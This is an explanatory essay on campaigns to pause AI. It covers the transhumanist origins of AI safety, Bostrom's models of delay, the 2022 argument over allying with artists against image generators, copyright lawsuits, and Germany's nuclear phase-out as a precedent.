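# Pro-technology AI safety researchers and their anti-technology allies in campaigns to pause AI

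## Why many AI safety researchers favour technology, and who else wants AI slowed

Campaigns to pause AI ask governments to halt the development of more powerful general-purpose AI until its developers can meet stated safety conditions. Most would leave alone existing systems and narrow AI, which is software built for one kind of task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. The demand came from AI safety, the field and community that works to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including human extinction. Its central worry is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work, which might pursue aims that nobody could correct.

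People in AI safety who want to halt AI development often favour technology in general. Several of the field's founders were transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. Artists, trade unions, religious conservatives and environmental groups have their own objections to AI, or to the companies that sell it. A campaign that hopes to change the law probably needs some of these groups. Can it work with them honestly, and without helping to block technology that it values?

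### From the Extropians to AI safety

In 1988 Max More and Tom Morrow began publishing *Extropy*, a magazine for people who expected technology to transform human life, and in 1992 they founded the Extropy Institute. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) lists "boundless expansion" and "dynamic optimism" among More's principles and describes a libertarian flavour in the early years. The institute's mailing list probably mattered more than its conferences. Its subscribers, known as Extropians, discussed life extension, copying minds into computers, nanotechnology that would build objects atom by atom, and machines smarter than people. They included Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American teenager with no education beyond school. In 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association as a more respectable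 home for these ideas.

Yudkowsky at first wanted superintelligence soon. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote a charter for a new mailing list that committed its members to bringing about the Singularity, when smarter-than-human minds begin to set the pace of progress, "as fast as possible". The charter also ruled out discussion of whether a given future was desirable in principle. The first message on another list, SL4 ("Shock Level Four"), went out on 6 February 2000, and its subscribers debated superintelligent AI and existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. That July, Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its stated mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. Yudkowsky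 concluded only over the next few years that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

Yudkowsky (2008) looked back on this change of mind in *Raised in Technophilia*. At nine he had read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a reply to predictions that the Earth was running out of resources, and he grew up with an aversion to anyone who said that technology has risks as well as benefits. He thought the record supported him. He cited an estimate that slow approval by the American drug regulator prevents 5,000 casualties a year but causes at least 20,000. His view began to change in 1997 or 1998, during an argument about nanotechnology, when fellow enthusiasts insisted that defending against it would be easy and he realised that everyone could die. In what he later called a mistake, he responded by pressing for AI at full speed so that it would arrive before nanotechnology.

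So Yudkowsky changed his mind about one technology. In *Raised in Technophilia* he still mostly held his earlier view of who had been wrong about vaccines and steam engines.

The old circle has since split. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer declares himself firmly pro-AI, describes an online debate that More, Yudkowsky and two other Extropians held in January 2026. More stressed that ageing will kill everyone now alive unless something like advanced AI helps. Yudkowsky wanted a global treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that refused to comply. Both men still want the long lives and abundance that people on the list used to discuss.

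### Why delay can look cheap, and to whom

Part of the disagreement is about facts, mainly how likely superintelligence is to kill everyone. Another part is about whose interests count, and two papers Bostrom wrote 23 years apart show how much the case for slowing AI depends on that.

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) begins with what sounds like a case for haste. Until humanity settles space, the energy of other stars goes unused. Bostrom takes the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxy groups that includes our own, to hold about 10^13 stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10^42 operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10^17. On these figures, each century of delay forgoes about 10^38 simulated human lives, or roughly 10^29 every second. If only biological humans count, at ten billion per star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives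 a second.

Yet Bostrom concludes that safety should come before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause lasts years or decades. If the usable future is *T* years long, a delay of *d* years loses at most the fraction *d/T* of its value, whereas cutting the risk of losing all of it by one percentage point gains a hundredth. The two balance when *d* is a hundredth of *T*, which is ten million years if *T* is a billion. Bostrom accordingly estimates that a one-point reduction in risk is worth a delay of over 10 million years. By this reasoning, a twenty-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk even slightly. The argument depends on counting possible future people as much as living ones and on distant benefits keeping most of their value.

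Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life, and a permanent ban on advanced technology might do that. A campaign that lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point but raised the chance of such a ban by the same amount would therefore have gained roughly nothing. So a total utilitarian could be comfortable with a long pause but still worry a great deal about who helps write it.

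Someone who counts only people now alive gets a different answer. Bostrom noted in 2003 that such a person has to weigh the danger of catastrophe against the danger of dying of old age before the benefits arrive. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence brought medicine that held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Building it at once, with a probability *x* that it kills everyone, therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true when *x* is below about 97 per cent.

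The 97 per cent figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, the same calculation would put the limit at a third.

Nor does Bostrom's model always favour immediate launch, since waiting can make the launch safer. Let *p* be the risk today, *r* the rate at which safety work shrinks it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The delay that maximises life expectancy is

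*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With his death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, and safety work that cuts the risk by a tenth each year, a starting risk of 5 per cent means launching at once. At 20 per cent the best wait is about eight months, at 50 per cent a little over nine years, and at 95 per cent about fifteen. More elaborate versions of the model lead him to the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth": reach the capability quickly, then pause for months or a few years, when researchers have the real system in front of them and can learn the most from each month.

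Pause campaigners want the halt to come earlier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 proposal, calls for a stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, on the ground that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. This disagreement seems easier to resolve than the one about ethics. Bostrom's late pause gains more safety per year of delay if a nearly finished superintelligence is safe to study, but it comes too late if studying one is dangerous.

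The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, himself worried about AI, calls the position of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* accelerationism in *Full speed ahead*, and finds it abhorrent. That reading is a little unfair. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, and in the forum version he says that any overall verdict would have to include other important factors. A reply beneath the paper, apparently his own, adds that he would not defend counting only living people as the correct view. But many ordinary people do care most about themselves and their families, and for them a long pause has a real downside.

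### Slowing one technology and speeding others

Advocates of a pause who like technology need a reason for treating AI differently from, say, vaccines. Bostrom (2002) supplied one in *Existential Risks*, which he called differential technological development. Yudkowsky had proposed something similar a year earlier and called it "selective support". Bostrom thought it nearly impossible to permanently stop any technology with large commercial potential, but he argued that people can influence the order in which technologies arrive by slowing dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. In biotechnology, that means developing vaccines, diagnostics and protective gear before better ways to make weapons.

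The principle does not determine which technologies to speed up and which to slow down. In 2002 Bostrom put superintelligence among those to speed up, because it could help the world survive nanotechnology. Supporters of a pause accept the same principle but put AI among those to slow down.

Anders Sandberg, another regular of the Extropians list, has looked at how such steering works in practice. In *Differential Technology Development*, he observes that there was no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and that they could have prevented the New World's great epidemics if they had come first. He also surveys past bans, which tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when a single body makes the decision. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models of the day and the work to exceed them,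 only partly fits that description. Its data centres are huge and easy to see, but many people want what they produce, and several governments would have to agree to a ban.

A pause on frontier AI differs from opposition to technology because it covers only one activity and is temporary. Even Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, who propose a treaty of unlimited duration, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. Bostrom notes that they hope genetically engineered geniuses will one day help humanity through the transition to superintelligence.

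Still, the line between restricting superintelligence and restricting other technology is less clear than campaigners sometimes suggest. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want would cover computing infrastructure and research on algorithms. The 2025 treaty proposal includes the concern that consumer computers will become dangerous if hardware trends continue, and measures to prevent that would affect much besides superintelligence. Laws made in a hurry may also be cruder than anyone's proposal. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists "overly broad or unenforceable restrictions" among the possible results of very rapid progress.

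### Who else wants AI slowed

Illustrators, writers and musicians object that companies trained AI on their work without permission or payment and now sell a substitute for it. Unions want to protect jobs and pay, and to bargain over how employers use AI, including to monitor staff.

Religious conservatives fear for human dignity and for children who confide in chatbots. Some also believe that wanting to build or become something more than human is an offence against God, so they oppose transhumanism too.

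Environmentalists point to the electricity, water and land that data centres consume. Advocates of degrowth go further, arguing that rich economies should deliberately use less energy and fewer materials. They would oppose many data centres even if the AI were perfectly safe.

AI ethics researchers study harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and the concentration of power in a few companies. Many of them think talk of extinction distracts from those harms. Two critics, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, say this talk comes from a family of ideas that includes transhumanism, and they coined the acronym TESCREAL for them.

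Many of these people reject the label "anti-technology", often with good reason. The Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 won a contract that lets writers use AI if the studio consents but bars studios from requiring it. Many AI ethics researchers are computer scientists. Even the original Luddites, English textile workers of the 1810s, mostly broke the machines that employers were using to undercut their wages. For that reason, some present-day critics take "neo-Luddite" as a compliment, though others consider it an insult.

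Awkwardly, though, some of the groups Yudkowsky grew up distrusting now oppose the same companies he does. Those groups included theologians and "the special interest groups who stood to lose", and his father used to joke that today's system would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. The AI safety community began to argue in earnest about whether to welcome these groups in late 2022, when the AI researcher Katja Grace published a case for slowing AI.

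### Two ideas about coalitions

The economist Bruce Yandle proposed a model of such partnerships in 1983. In the American South, both Baptists and bootleggers supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists had moral reasons, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, had no legal competition on those days. The two groups did not have to meet or say anything they did not believe. The Baptists gave the laws a respectable public justification, and the laws suited both groups because they stopped the shops from selling but did little about drinking.

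Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" model to AI in his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". His Baptists are sincere believers in AI catastrophe, and his bootleggers are the heads of leading AI companies, who would profit from licensing rules that kept out start-ups and freely available models. Andreessen also has a financial stake in the outcome, though that does not make him wrong about licensing. The model fits a pause less well, because a pause would stop the leading companies' main project first, even if it also kept rivals from catching up. Among the groups that want AI slowed, artists and unions have the clearest economic stake, and they state it openly.

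Yandle's two groups wanted the same law, but sometimes allies share only a word. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, called this a "conflationary alliance" in 2023, after asking about thirty people what they meant by "consciousness" and getting some seventeen different answers. They could all agree that consciousness matters as long as nobody defined it. "Stop AI" can work the same way. A safety researcher may mean a temporary halt to training the largest models, while an illustrator may mean the end of image generators. They can march together, but a legislator has to choose one meaning, and then only one of them gets what they wanted.

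### Four questions

The answers to four questions about each case from 2022 to 2026 show the drawbacks and achievements of such an alliance.

1. What did the allies want? A union that wins job guarantees, or an artist who wins payment, may have no further reason to care whether anyone builds superintelligence.
2. What would the shared demand restrict? It might reach only the most dangerous AI, or it might catch medical software and ordinary computing as well. For anyone who shares Bostrom's worry about lives lost to delay, much depends on the difference.
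3. Did anyone have to repeat claims they thought false? The Baptists never did. A safety researcher who thinks a popular complaint about AI is mistaken may come under pressure to pass it on anyway.
4. How was the alliance organised, and what came of it? Some groups run a big tent, admitting anyone who shares the demand whatever their reason. Others sign a single joint statement, or campaign separately for the same law.

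## Artists against image generators, 2022: the first argument over allies

In 2022 several companies released programs that turn a written description into a picture within seconds. Stability AI, a London company, released one called Stable Diffusion in August. It was trained on billions of captioned images from the web, including work by living illustrators whom nobody had asked for permission or offered to pay. Users soon found that adding an illustrator's name to the description produced a passable imitation of that person's style.

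In December artists covered the front page of ArtStation, a portfolio site for people who work in games and film, with copies of a placard against AI-generated images. The Concept Art Association, a group for artists in those industries, began raising money for a lobbyist to press for stricter copyright law in Washington.

On 22 December, during the artists' protests, Grace (2022) argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that AI safety researchers had dismissed the idea of slowing AI without much thought. Her essay is not about artists, and its illustration came from Midjourney, one of the image generators the artists were protesting against. But her readers could now see a large, angry group that also wanted AI slowed, and within days some readers were arguing about whether to join them.

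### Grace's case for slowing AI

Grace, who worked at the research group AI Impacts, complained of a double standard. People in AI safety had spent a decade and a half trying to design a superintelligence that would treat humanity well, undeterred by the difficulty, yet they thought it hopelessly ambitious to persuade others not to build a dangerous one. She used "slowing down" to mean anything from a general fall in funding to a halt on one category of work until someone could show that it was safe. She tentatively favored slowing AI down, and mainly wanted people to think about it.

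Grace suspected some of the resistance was emotional. People who hope AI will cure ageing do not want to die just before it does, and people who appreciate what technology has done for humanity can find it "painful to be superficially on the side of Luddism". She answered that favouring technology has always meant preferring good technologies to bad ones. If superintelligence is very likely to destroy the world, then leaving it out of a technological utopia is "about as luddite as refusing to have radioactive toothpaste". She also thought narrow AI might provide much of the medicine people hoped for, though she admitted that others disagreed.

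Grace argued that restraint is ordinary by listing valuable technologies that societies have held back, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The list shows that caution can hold up a useful technology for decades, but it is awkward evidence for anyone who likes technology. The strep A ban is the kind of decision that Yudkowsky grew up deploring, and opponents of a pause fear that regulators would treat AI as they treated nuclear power.

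Another objection is that if one country slows down, another will win the race. Grace replied with a simple game in which two players each choose whether to build. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes ten from the other. With only these payoffs, each player does better by building, whatever the other does. Now suppose that if either player builds, there is a probability *q* that everything is destroyed and both lose ten. Building alone is then worth 9 − 20*q*, against zero if both hold off, so holding off is better when *q* is above 45 per cent. Building against a rival who also builds is worth −1 − 10*q*, against −10 for holding off, so building is better until *q* reaches 90 per cent. Between those figures, each player does best by copying the other. Grace used 50 per cent as her example.

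In that middle range, it may be enough for each side to believe that the other finds the project distasteful, and no world government is needed. Artists and the general public can supply that distaste. Grace compared this to Victorian clothing, which many people find handsome but nobody wears, mostly because nobody else does.

Grace invented the numbers in her game, as she said, and its conclusion depends on them. She reported that the median machine learning researcher in a survey put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 per cent, and at those odds both players in her game should build. But the game treats extinction as no worse than losing the race. If extinction is a loss of a hundred units instead of ten, building alone is no longer worthwhile once the chance of extinction reaches about 8 per cent.

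Grace's most useful claim for anyone thinking about allies appears under the heading "Obstruction doesn't need discernment". Some of her colleagues worried that regulators and the public would misunderstand advanced AI and demand the wrong rules. Grace thought this mattered little if the aim was only to slow AI down, because badly designed rules often slow things down, usually by accident. People who generally dislike genetic engineering, for example, can impede it without understanding it. She tentatively expected that even poorly aimed efforts against things close to AI would slow AI on the whole.

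Readers noticed that this conflicts with the toothpaste example. Choosing good technologies over bad ones takes discernment, and a public that dislikes everything related to AI will also dislike the narrow medical AI that Grace wanted to keep.

### Barnett's reply

Four days later, Matthew Barnett, who studied and forecast AI progress, published *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* (Barnett, 2022). Grace had thanked him, among others, for discussing her essay, and he was sympathetic to many of her arguments but not to the protest. He felt for artists who would lose income, but he thought the value of nearly free, personalised entertainment would be "truly massive". He expected most readers of LessWrong, the forum where much of the AI safety community argues, to agree.

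Barnett first distinguished two kinds of alliance. He saw little harm in a safety researcher telling the artists "I agree with delaying AI, but not for that reason". He objected to helping them win their particular policies in the hope of buying time. He thought this was possibly "mildly dishonest" and would also backfire.

The main reason is that AI progress depends on at least three inputs: computing power (usually called compute), data, and better algorithms. Slowing all of them would give everyone more time, no matter who did it, but a rule that restricts only one lets the others keep improving. Copyright law would restrict data while chips kept getting faster and researchers kept finding better methods.

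Restricting data can create what researchers call an overhang. If the restriction later falls away, developers can combine the newly available data with years of accumulated hardware and ideas, and capabilities may jump too quickly for anyone to prepare. Barnett mentioned this, but his argument did not depend on it. He cared more about the kind of AI that would result, since a shortage of compute will lead to different systems than a shortage of data, and some systems are easier to align, or make pursue the aims people intend, than others. So he wanted restrictions chosen for their effect on safety. This applies Bostrom's idea of differential technological development to the ingredients of a single technology.

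*Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* then considered what would follow if the artists won completely and companies could train only on permissively licensed work, such as books old enough to be out of copyright. Talking to such a system might be like talking to someone from over 95 years ago. Researchers could also lose data they need for alignment, and nobody can say in advance which data that will be. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, made a stronger version of this argument in the comments. He argued that language models learn human values largely by imitating what people have written, so a model trained on fewer people's writing would learn those values less well, and anyone whose writing was excluded would have no influence on it.

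Barnett also worried that once Congress had built a system of AI regulation around copyright, it might be very hard to replace with a better one. Barnett therefore thought "better than nothing" was a poor reason to support a bill.

He made one large exception. If very powerful AI was less than five years away, there might be no time for anything better, and helping friendly groups pass badly designed rules would be "desperate, but sensible". He was a bit more optimistic about the time left. With more than five years, there would be other chances to regulate, and he thought it more honest, and probably more effective, to ask openly for rules to prevent human extinction.

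### What the artists were asking for

Several people replied that Barnett was attacking a straw man. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, said he knew of nobody who wanted to adopt the artists' whole programme. He said people were proposing to work with the artists for specific purposes, which Barnett had not argued against. Lauro Langosco similarly wrote that a successful alliance would look for common interests and push for those.

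A commenter called c.trout, who was happy to reclaim the word "Luddite", thought Barnett had also misdescribed the artists. They wanted companies to ask permission or pay, and c.trout had not heard any of them call for an absolute ban on training with copyrighted work. Nor had anyone proposed to stop companies collecting ordinary text from the internet, so c.trout found the model from 95 years ago far-fetched. Artists were also pointing to a double standard. Music companies defend their copyrights aggressively, so developers of music generators had been more careful about what they trained on. c.trout asked whether Dance Diffusion, a music generator, was any less aligned than Stable Diffusion. It was hard even to say what the question meant, which is a fair objection to the claim that data restrictions damage alignment.

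Jaime Sevilla, who studies trends in AI, tried to list what the movement would probably support:

- no copyright in AI-generated images
- training only on work whose owners had opted in
- labels on AI-made content
- pressure on social media companies to show less of it

He thought labels would be slightly good for safety and was undecided about the others. He also doubted that tighter copyright would hinder alignment work, because most of the data it needs, such as people's ratings of a model's answers, is not public.

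Casper also objected that slowing any risky branch of AI has some value. He argued that strict copyright rules would make image generators harder to develop and sell, cutting the income of companies that were also building more dangerous systems, and might set a precedent for other kinds of AI. He thought the important question was whether a rule would obstruct alignment research more than dangerous research, and he asked Barnett for a plausible scenario in which a copyright law would.

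This reply seems the strongest because it argues on Barnett's own terms. Chris Leong, another commenter, suggested a partial answer, which was that copyright rules might bind the more responsible companies in Western countries but not less responsible ones elsewhere.

Barnett conceded that he had been vague, said he was not asking anyone to refuse to work with people he might call neo-Luddites, and changed his title back to one beginning with "Slightly". But he said he would not endorse giving money to the artists' lobbying campaign.

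### When a limit helps and when it hurts

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of alignment, wrote the most careful of the comments. She doubted that today's methods contain every ingredient of general intelligence, but thought they might still stumble on it by brute force, much as evolution eventually produced human beings. An AI that arrived that way would probably have aims of its own, whatever its makers had been trying to teach it. She therefore distinguished three amounts of resources, which can be compute or data:

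- the amount needed to reach powerful AI by brute force with something like today's methods, which would produce an unaligned system
- the amount needed with ideal methods but no attempt at alignment
- the amount needed to build an aligned system

Building unaligned AI with ideal methods requires the smallest amount. Kosoy guessed that building aligned AI on good theory would require less than building unaligned AI by brute force. Suppose that brute force needs 100 units, ideal methods without alignment need 10, and aligned AI needs 40, and that a law caps every project at some number of units.

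| Cap | Brute force (100) | Ideal methods, unaligned (10) | Aligned AI (40) | What the cap does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | possible | possible | possible | Too lax: companies can blunder into dangerous AI |
| 60 | blocked | possible | possible | Helps: blocks the blunder and leaves room for alignment |
| 25 | blocked | possible | blocked | Hurts once someone finds the ideal methods |
| 5 | blocked | blocked | blocked | Buys time |

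Under a cap of 60, someone with ideal methods could still build dangerous AI, which takes them only 10 units. The cap helps because they could also use the extra 30 units needed for alignment. Under a cap of 25 they could not, so the only powerful AI anyone could build would be unaligned. A cap of 5 is too low for even that, but if legislators relax it gradually it will pass through 25. To avoid this, they would have to raise it from below 10 to above 40 in one step.

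If Kosoy's guess is wrong and aligned AI needs, say, 120 units instead of 40, every cap that blocks brute force also blocks aligned AI, so a limit can only gain time.

The model also describes Barnett's fear about copyright. A law that cut data to 25 units and left compute alone would block aligned AI but not the least demanding kind of unaligned AI. Nobody knows whether any real copyright law would do this, because nobody knows the three numbers. Kosoy thought that most restrictions on data and compute might well do more good than harm, but saw arguments both ways. The model does at least undermine the case for indiscriminate obstruction, because it shows how a stricter limit can be more dangerous than a looser one.

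### Habryka's second thoughts

A year later, LessWrong held its annual vote on which older posts had lasting value. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (RobertM, 2023) listed Grace's essay ninth by votes among 339 nominated posts. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site and had read an early draft, wrote in a review that the essay was among the most important posts of 2022. He thought that he and many others had begun to treat slowing AI as a serious goal around the time it appeared.

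He also gave himself some credit for having been very hesitant about the draft. He thought technological progress had been the main force behind humanity's success, and that this should create a huge presumption against stopping almost any of it. But most of the arguments he had seen gain support against AI were about lost jobs, copyright, disinformation or the decline of traditional romance. Anyone who accepted these as reasons to stop AI would have to oppose a great deal of other technology too.

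Habryka thought allying was probably a good call. But he felt how easy it would be to make headway by joining people who had these complaints and cared little about extinction, and he found it hard to be in an alliance without starting to blur its beliefs with his own. Barnett had worried about laws, while Habryka worried more about how the campaign would affect the campaigners. His review describes people around him already arguing more rhetorically than he liked.

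### How the artists' demands fared

The 2022 argument produced no formal alliance. Some artists later joined PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA signed a joint declaration in 2026, but the illustrators fought for their copyright demands largely on their own.

The artists got one item on Sevilla's list without any new law. In February 2023 the United States Copyright Office refused copyright protection for the Midjourney images in a comic book, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court confirmed that a copyrighted work needs a human author. There has also been progress on labeling. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and the European Union's AI Act contains a similar duty.

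Artists have had little success in making AI companies ask permission before training on their work. European law instead lets copyright owners opt out, so artists have to do the work of refusing. In the United States, three illustrators, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt in January 2023. A judge allowed their main copyright claims to proceed in August 2024, but the case had not gone to trial by the end of 2025.

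Courts ruled on writers' lawsuits first. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought but could not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books. Two days after Alsup's decision, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta in a similar case but warned that authors with better evidence of damage to their market might win. In Europe, the High Court in London rejected most of a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI in November 2025, while a Munich court held OpenAI liable the same month over song lyrics that its models had memorised.

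News publishers and record companies have sold licences to AI developers. Such deals suit companies with large catalogues, but an illustrator with a few hundred pictures has little to sell and no practical way to stop developers from using them. The artists who began the protest therefore seem to have gained the least from it.

As a forecast, Barnett's model from 95 years ago was wrong, and Casper was right to doubt that Congress would overhaul copyright so drastically. Grace's expectation that clumsy opposition would slow AI anyway has not held up well either, at least in this case. Anthropic's settlement was a large sum for the authors, but the company announced in the same month that it had raised $13 billion. Frontier models kept improving quickly through 2026.

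Barnett's account of inputs explains much of this. When one kind of data became expensive or legally risky, developers turned to others. They bought and scanned books, paid for licences, had models generate training material, and trained models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check. Copyright became a business expense. This episode is only a weak test of Grace's claim, because the artists never won the strict rule they wanted. A law requiring permission for every work would have hurt the companies more, but it might also have hurt narrow AI for medicine, since most recent scientific papers are under copyright.

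### The five-year condition

Barnett's forecasts changed quickly. On 16 March 2023 he posted "Conceding a short timelines bet early" on LessWrong, less than three months after writing that five years was probably too pessimistic. His politics did not change to match. In April 2024 he wrote in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, that his views on AI risk made him more optimistic than most of his readers and less inclined to support heavy regulation. A year later he helped found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work.

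Many people now expect something that would satisfy Barnett's condition by about December 2027, five years after his essay. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a blog post from August, describes humanity as on the verge of enormous technological progress in an extremely short period, and argues for a slower pace so that society can adapt. By Barnett's rule, anyone who agrees about the speed must conclude that an alliance with the artists would have been sensible in 2022.

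That conclusion has two problems. First, Barnett thought short timelines would leave no second chance to regulate AI for the right reasons, but he was too pessimistic, because within months of his essay thousands of people were publicly asking for a pause on safety grounds. Second, a desperate measure has to work quickly. The illustrators sued three weeks after Barnett wrote, and three years later they had no verdict. If powerful AI is less than five years away, a copyright campaign is likely to finish after it arrives, so shorter timelines made this alliance less useful to people concerned about superintelligence.

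## The anti-nuclear movement as a precedent

Opponents of nuclear energy got much further than the illustrators, who never won a rule strict enough to slow AI. Both sides of the debate over pausing AI cite the anti-nuclear movement, but they usually mean different campaigns. Critics of a pause mean the movement against nuclear power, which they blame for frightening rich countries away from a clean source of electricity. Supporters mean the campaign in the early 1980s to freeze the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals.

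Many activists belonged to both the movement against nuclear weapons and the movement against nuclear power, but it was possible to join one without the other. Hans Bethe, a physicist who helped build the first atomic bomb, later argued for nuclear power and against new weapons systems. An AI safety researcher who wants better medical software but no superintelligence is in much the same position.

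### The safety record of reactors

Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* gives the number of deaths each source causes per terawatt-hour of electricity, about what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. The figures include air pollution and accidents, from mining the fuel to running the plant.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 25 |
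| Oil | 18 |
| Gas | 3 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure is based on 433 deaths from the Chernobyl accident in 1986 and 2,314 from Fukushima in 2011. Nearly all the Fukushima deaths were caused by the strain of evacuation. Reactors generated 96,876 terawatt-hours between 1965 and 2021, so the rate is 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour. Estimates of Chernobyl's eventual toll vary widely, but even a toll of 60,000 would raise the rate only to about 0.6, well below that of gas. The fossil fuel figures come from European power stations with good pollution controls, and Our World in Data suspects that the world averages are four to nine times higher.

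Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, used similar rates to estimate how many deaths reactors had prevented. They assumed that without nuclear power, coal would have supplied about 95 per cent of that electricity and gas the rest. Replacing a terawatt-hour of nuclear electricity with that mixture causes about 27 deaths. Reactors generated roughly 67,000 terawatt-hours between 1971 and 2009, so they prevented about 1.84 million deaths. The same method attributes 4,900 deaths to nuclear power itself. The fossil fuel rates could be four times too high or too low, so the true number of deaths prevented might be anywhere from about half a million to seven million.

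These are the benefits of the reactors that countries built. A critic who blames protesters for lost lives needs to know how many more reactors countries would have built without the protests.

### Germany's phase-out

The best evidence comes from Germany, where people had protested at reactor sites since the 1970s. Fallout from Chernobyl in 1986 hardened opposition, and after the 1998 election the Green Party joined the government, which banned new reactors and negotiated the closure of existing ones. Angela Merkel's government later extended the newest reactors' lives into the 2030s. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan, and about 250,000 Germans demonstrated over the following weeks. Merkel suspended the extensions, at first for three months, and took eight older reactors offline for testing. By May the government had decided to keep those eight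 closed and shut the other nine by 2022. The government later delayed the last three closures until April 2023 because of the gas shortage that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) estimates the effects of the closures up to 2017. It uses a machine learning model, trained on hourly records of German electricity, to predict how much each power station would have produced with and without the closures. The closures reduced nuclear output by about 53 terawatt-hours a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 of these, imports 10 and gas 8, and most of the rest came from lignite, a dirtier kind of coal. Carbon dioxide emissions from power generation were 13 per cent higher, and air pollution killed more than 1,100 extra people a year, or about 21 for each lost terawatt-hour, which fits the rates in the table.

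The estimated number of deaths depends on the method. Jarvis and colleagues calculated 1,100 a year from the stations' reported emissions. When they instead used readings from pollution monitors and counted only people living within 20 kilometres of a station, the estimated damage fell from $8.7 billion to $4.3 billion a year, which implies about 540 deaths a year. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a more recent study, estimates 5,800 avoidable deaths since 2011, or somewhat under 500 a year. The first version of the Jarvis paper put the total cost to society at $12 billion a year. The final version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), gives €3 billion to €8 billion.

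Some estimates of the phase-out's costs may still be too high. After deciding on the phase-out, Germany raised its target for renewable electricity in 2020 from 30 to 35 per cent, so without the closures it might have built less wind and solar power. Even so, Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the danger of an accident to think the benefits outweighed the costs. In a 2015 survey, more than 81 per cent of German residents approved of the phase-out. Journalists rarely attribute deaths from air pollution to energy policy.

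The anti-nuclear movement is an uncomfortable precedent for anyone considering an alliance with groups that dislike technology. It was sincere and popular, and it won, but hundreds of people a year died as a result, and few of its supporters noticed.

### How much protest had to do with it

Germany closed working reactors for political reasons. In the United States, reactors became far too expensive to build, and critics of the anti-nuclear movement often blame the movement for that too.

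According to Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, the cost of nuclear power had been falling quickly until the late 1960s and 1970s, when it began to rise quickly and construction stalled. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, reports that American builders finished a reactor in roughly three to five years during the 1960s, but commonly needed 12 to 17 years for one of the same type by the late 1970s.

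In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues examined 107 American plants and found that the cost of a plant more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, although engineers usually expect costs to fall with experience. They then divided the cost of one common design into 61 items and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineers' time and on-site supervision, accounted for 72 per cent of the increase. An official database from 1988 attributes the rise to a proliferation of safety rules, work redone when the rules changed, and the low morale that resulted.

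Eash-Gates and colleagues also studied the airtight steel and concrete building that surrounds the reactor. About 30 per cent of the increase in its cost between 1976 and 2017 came from safety procedures that interrupted work on site. Redesign, some of it for safety, accounted for another 30 per cent, and the rest came from a general decline in productivity. In one survey, workers attributed 27 per cent of their unproductive time to a lack of materials and tools, which is hard to blame on protesters or regulators. Direct spending on this building is 3 to 4 per cent of a plant's cost, so the shares may differ for the rest of the plant.

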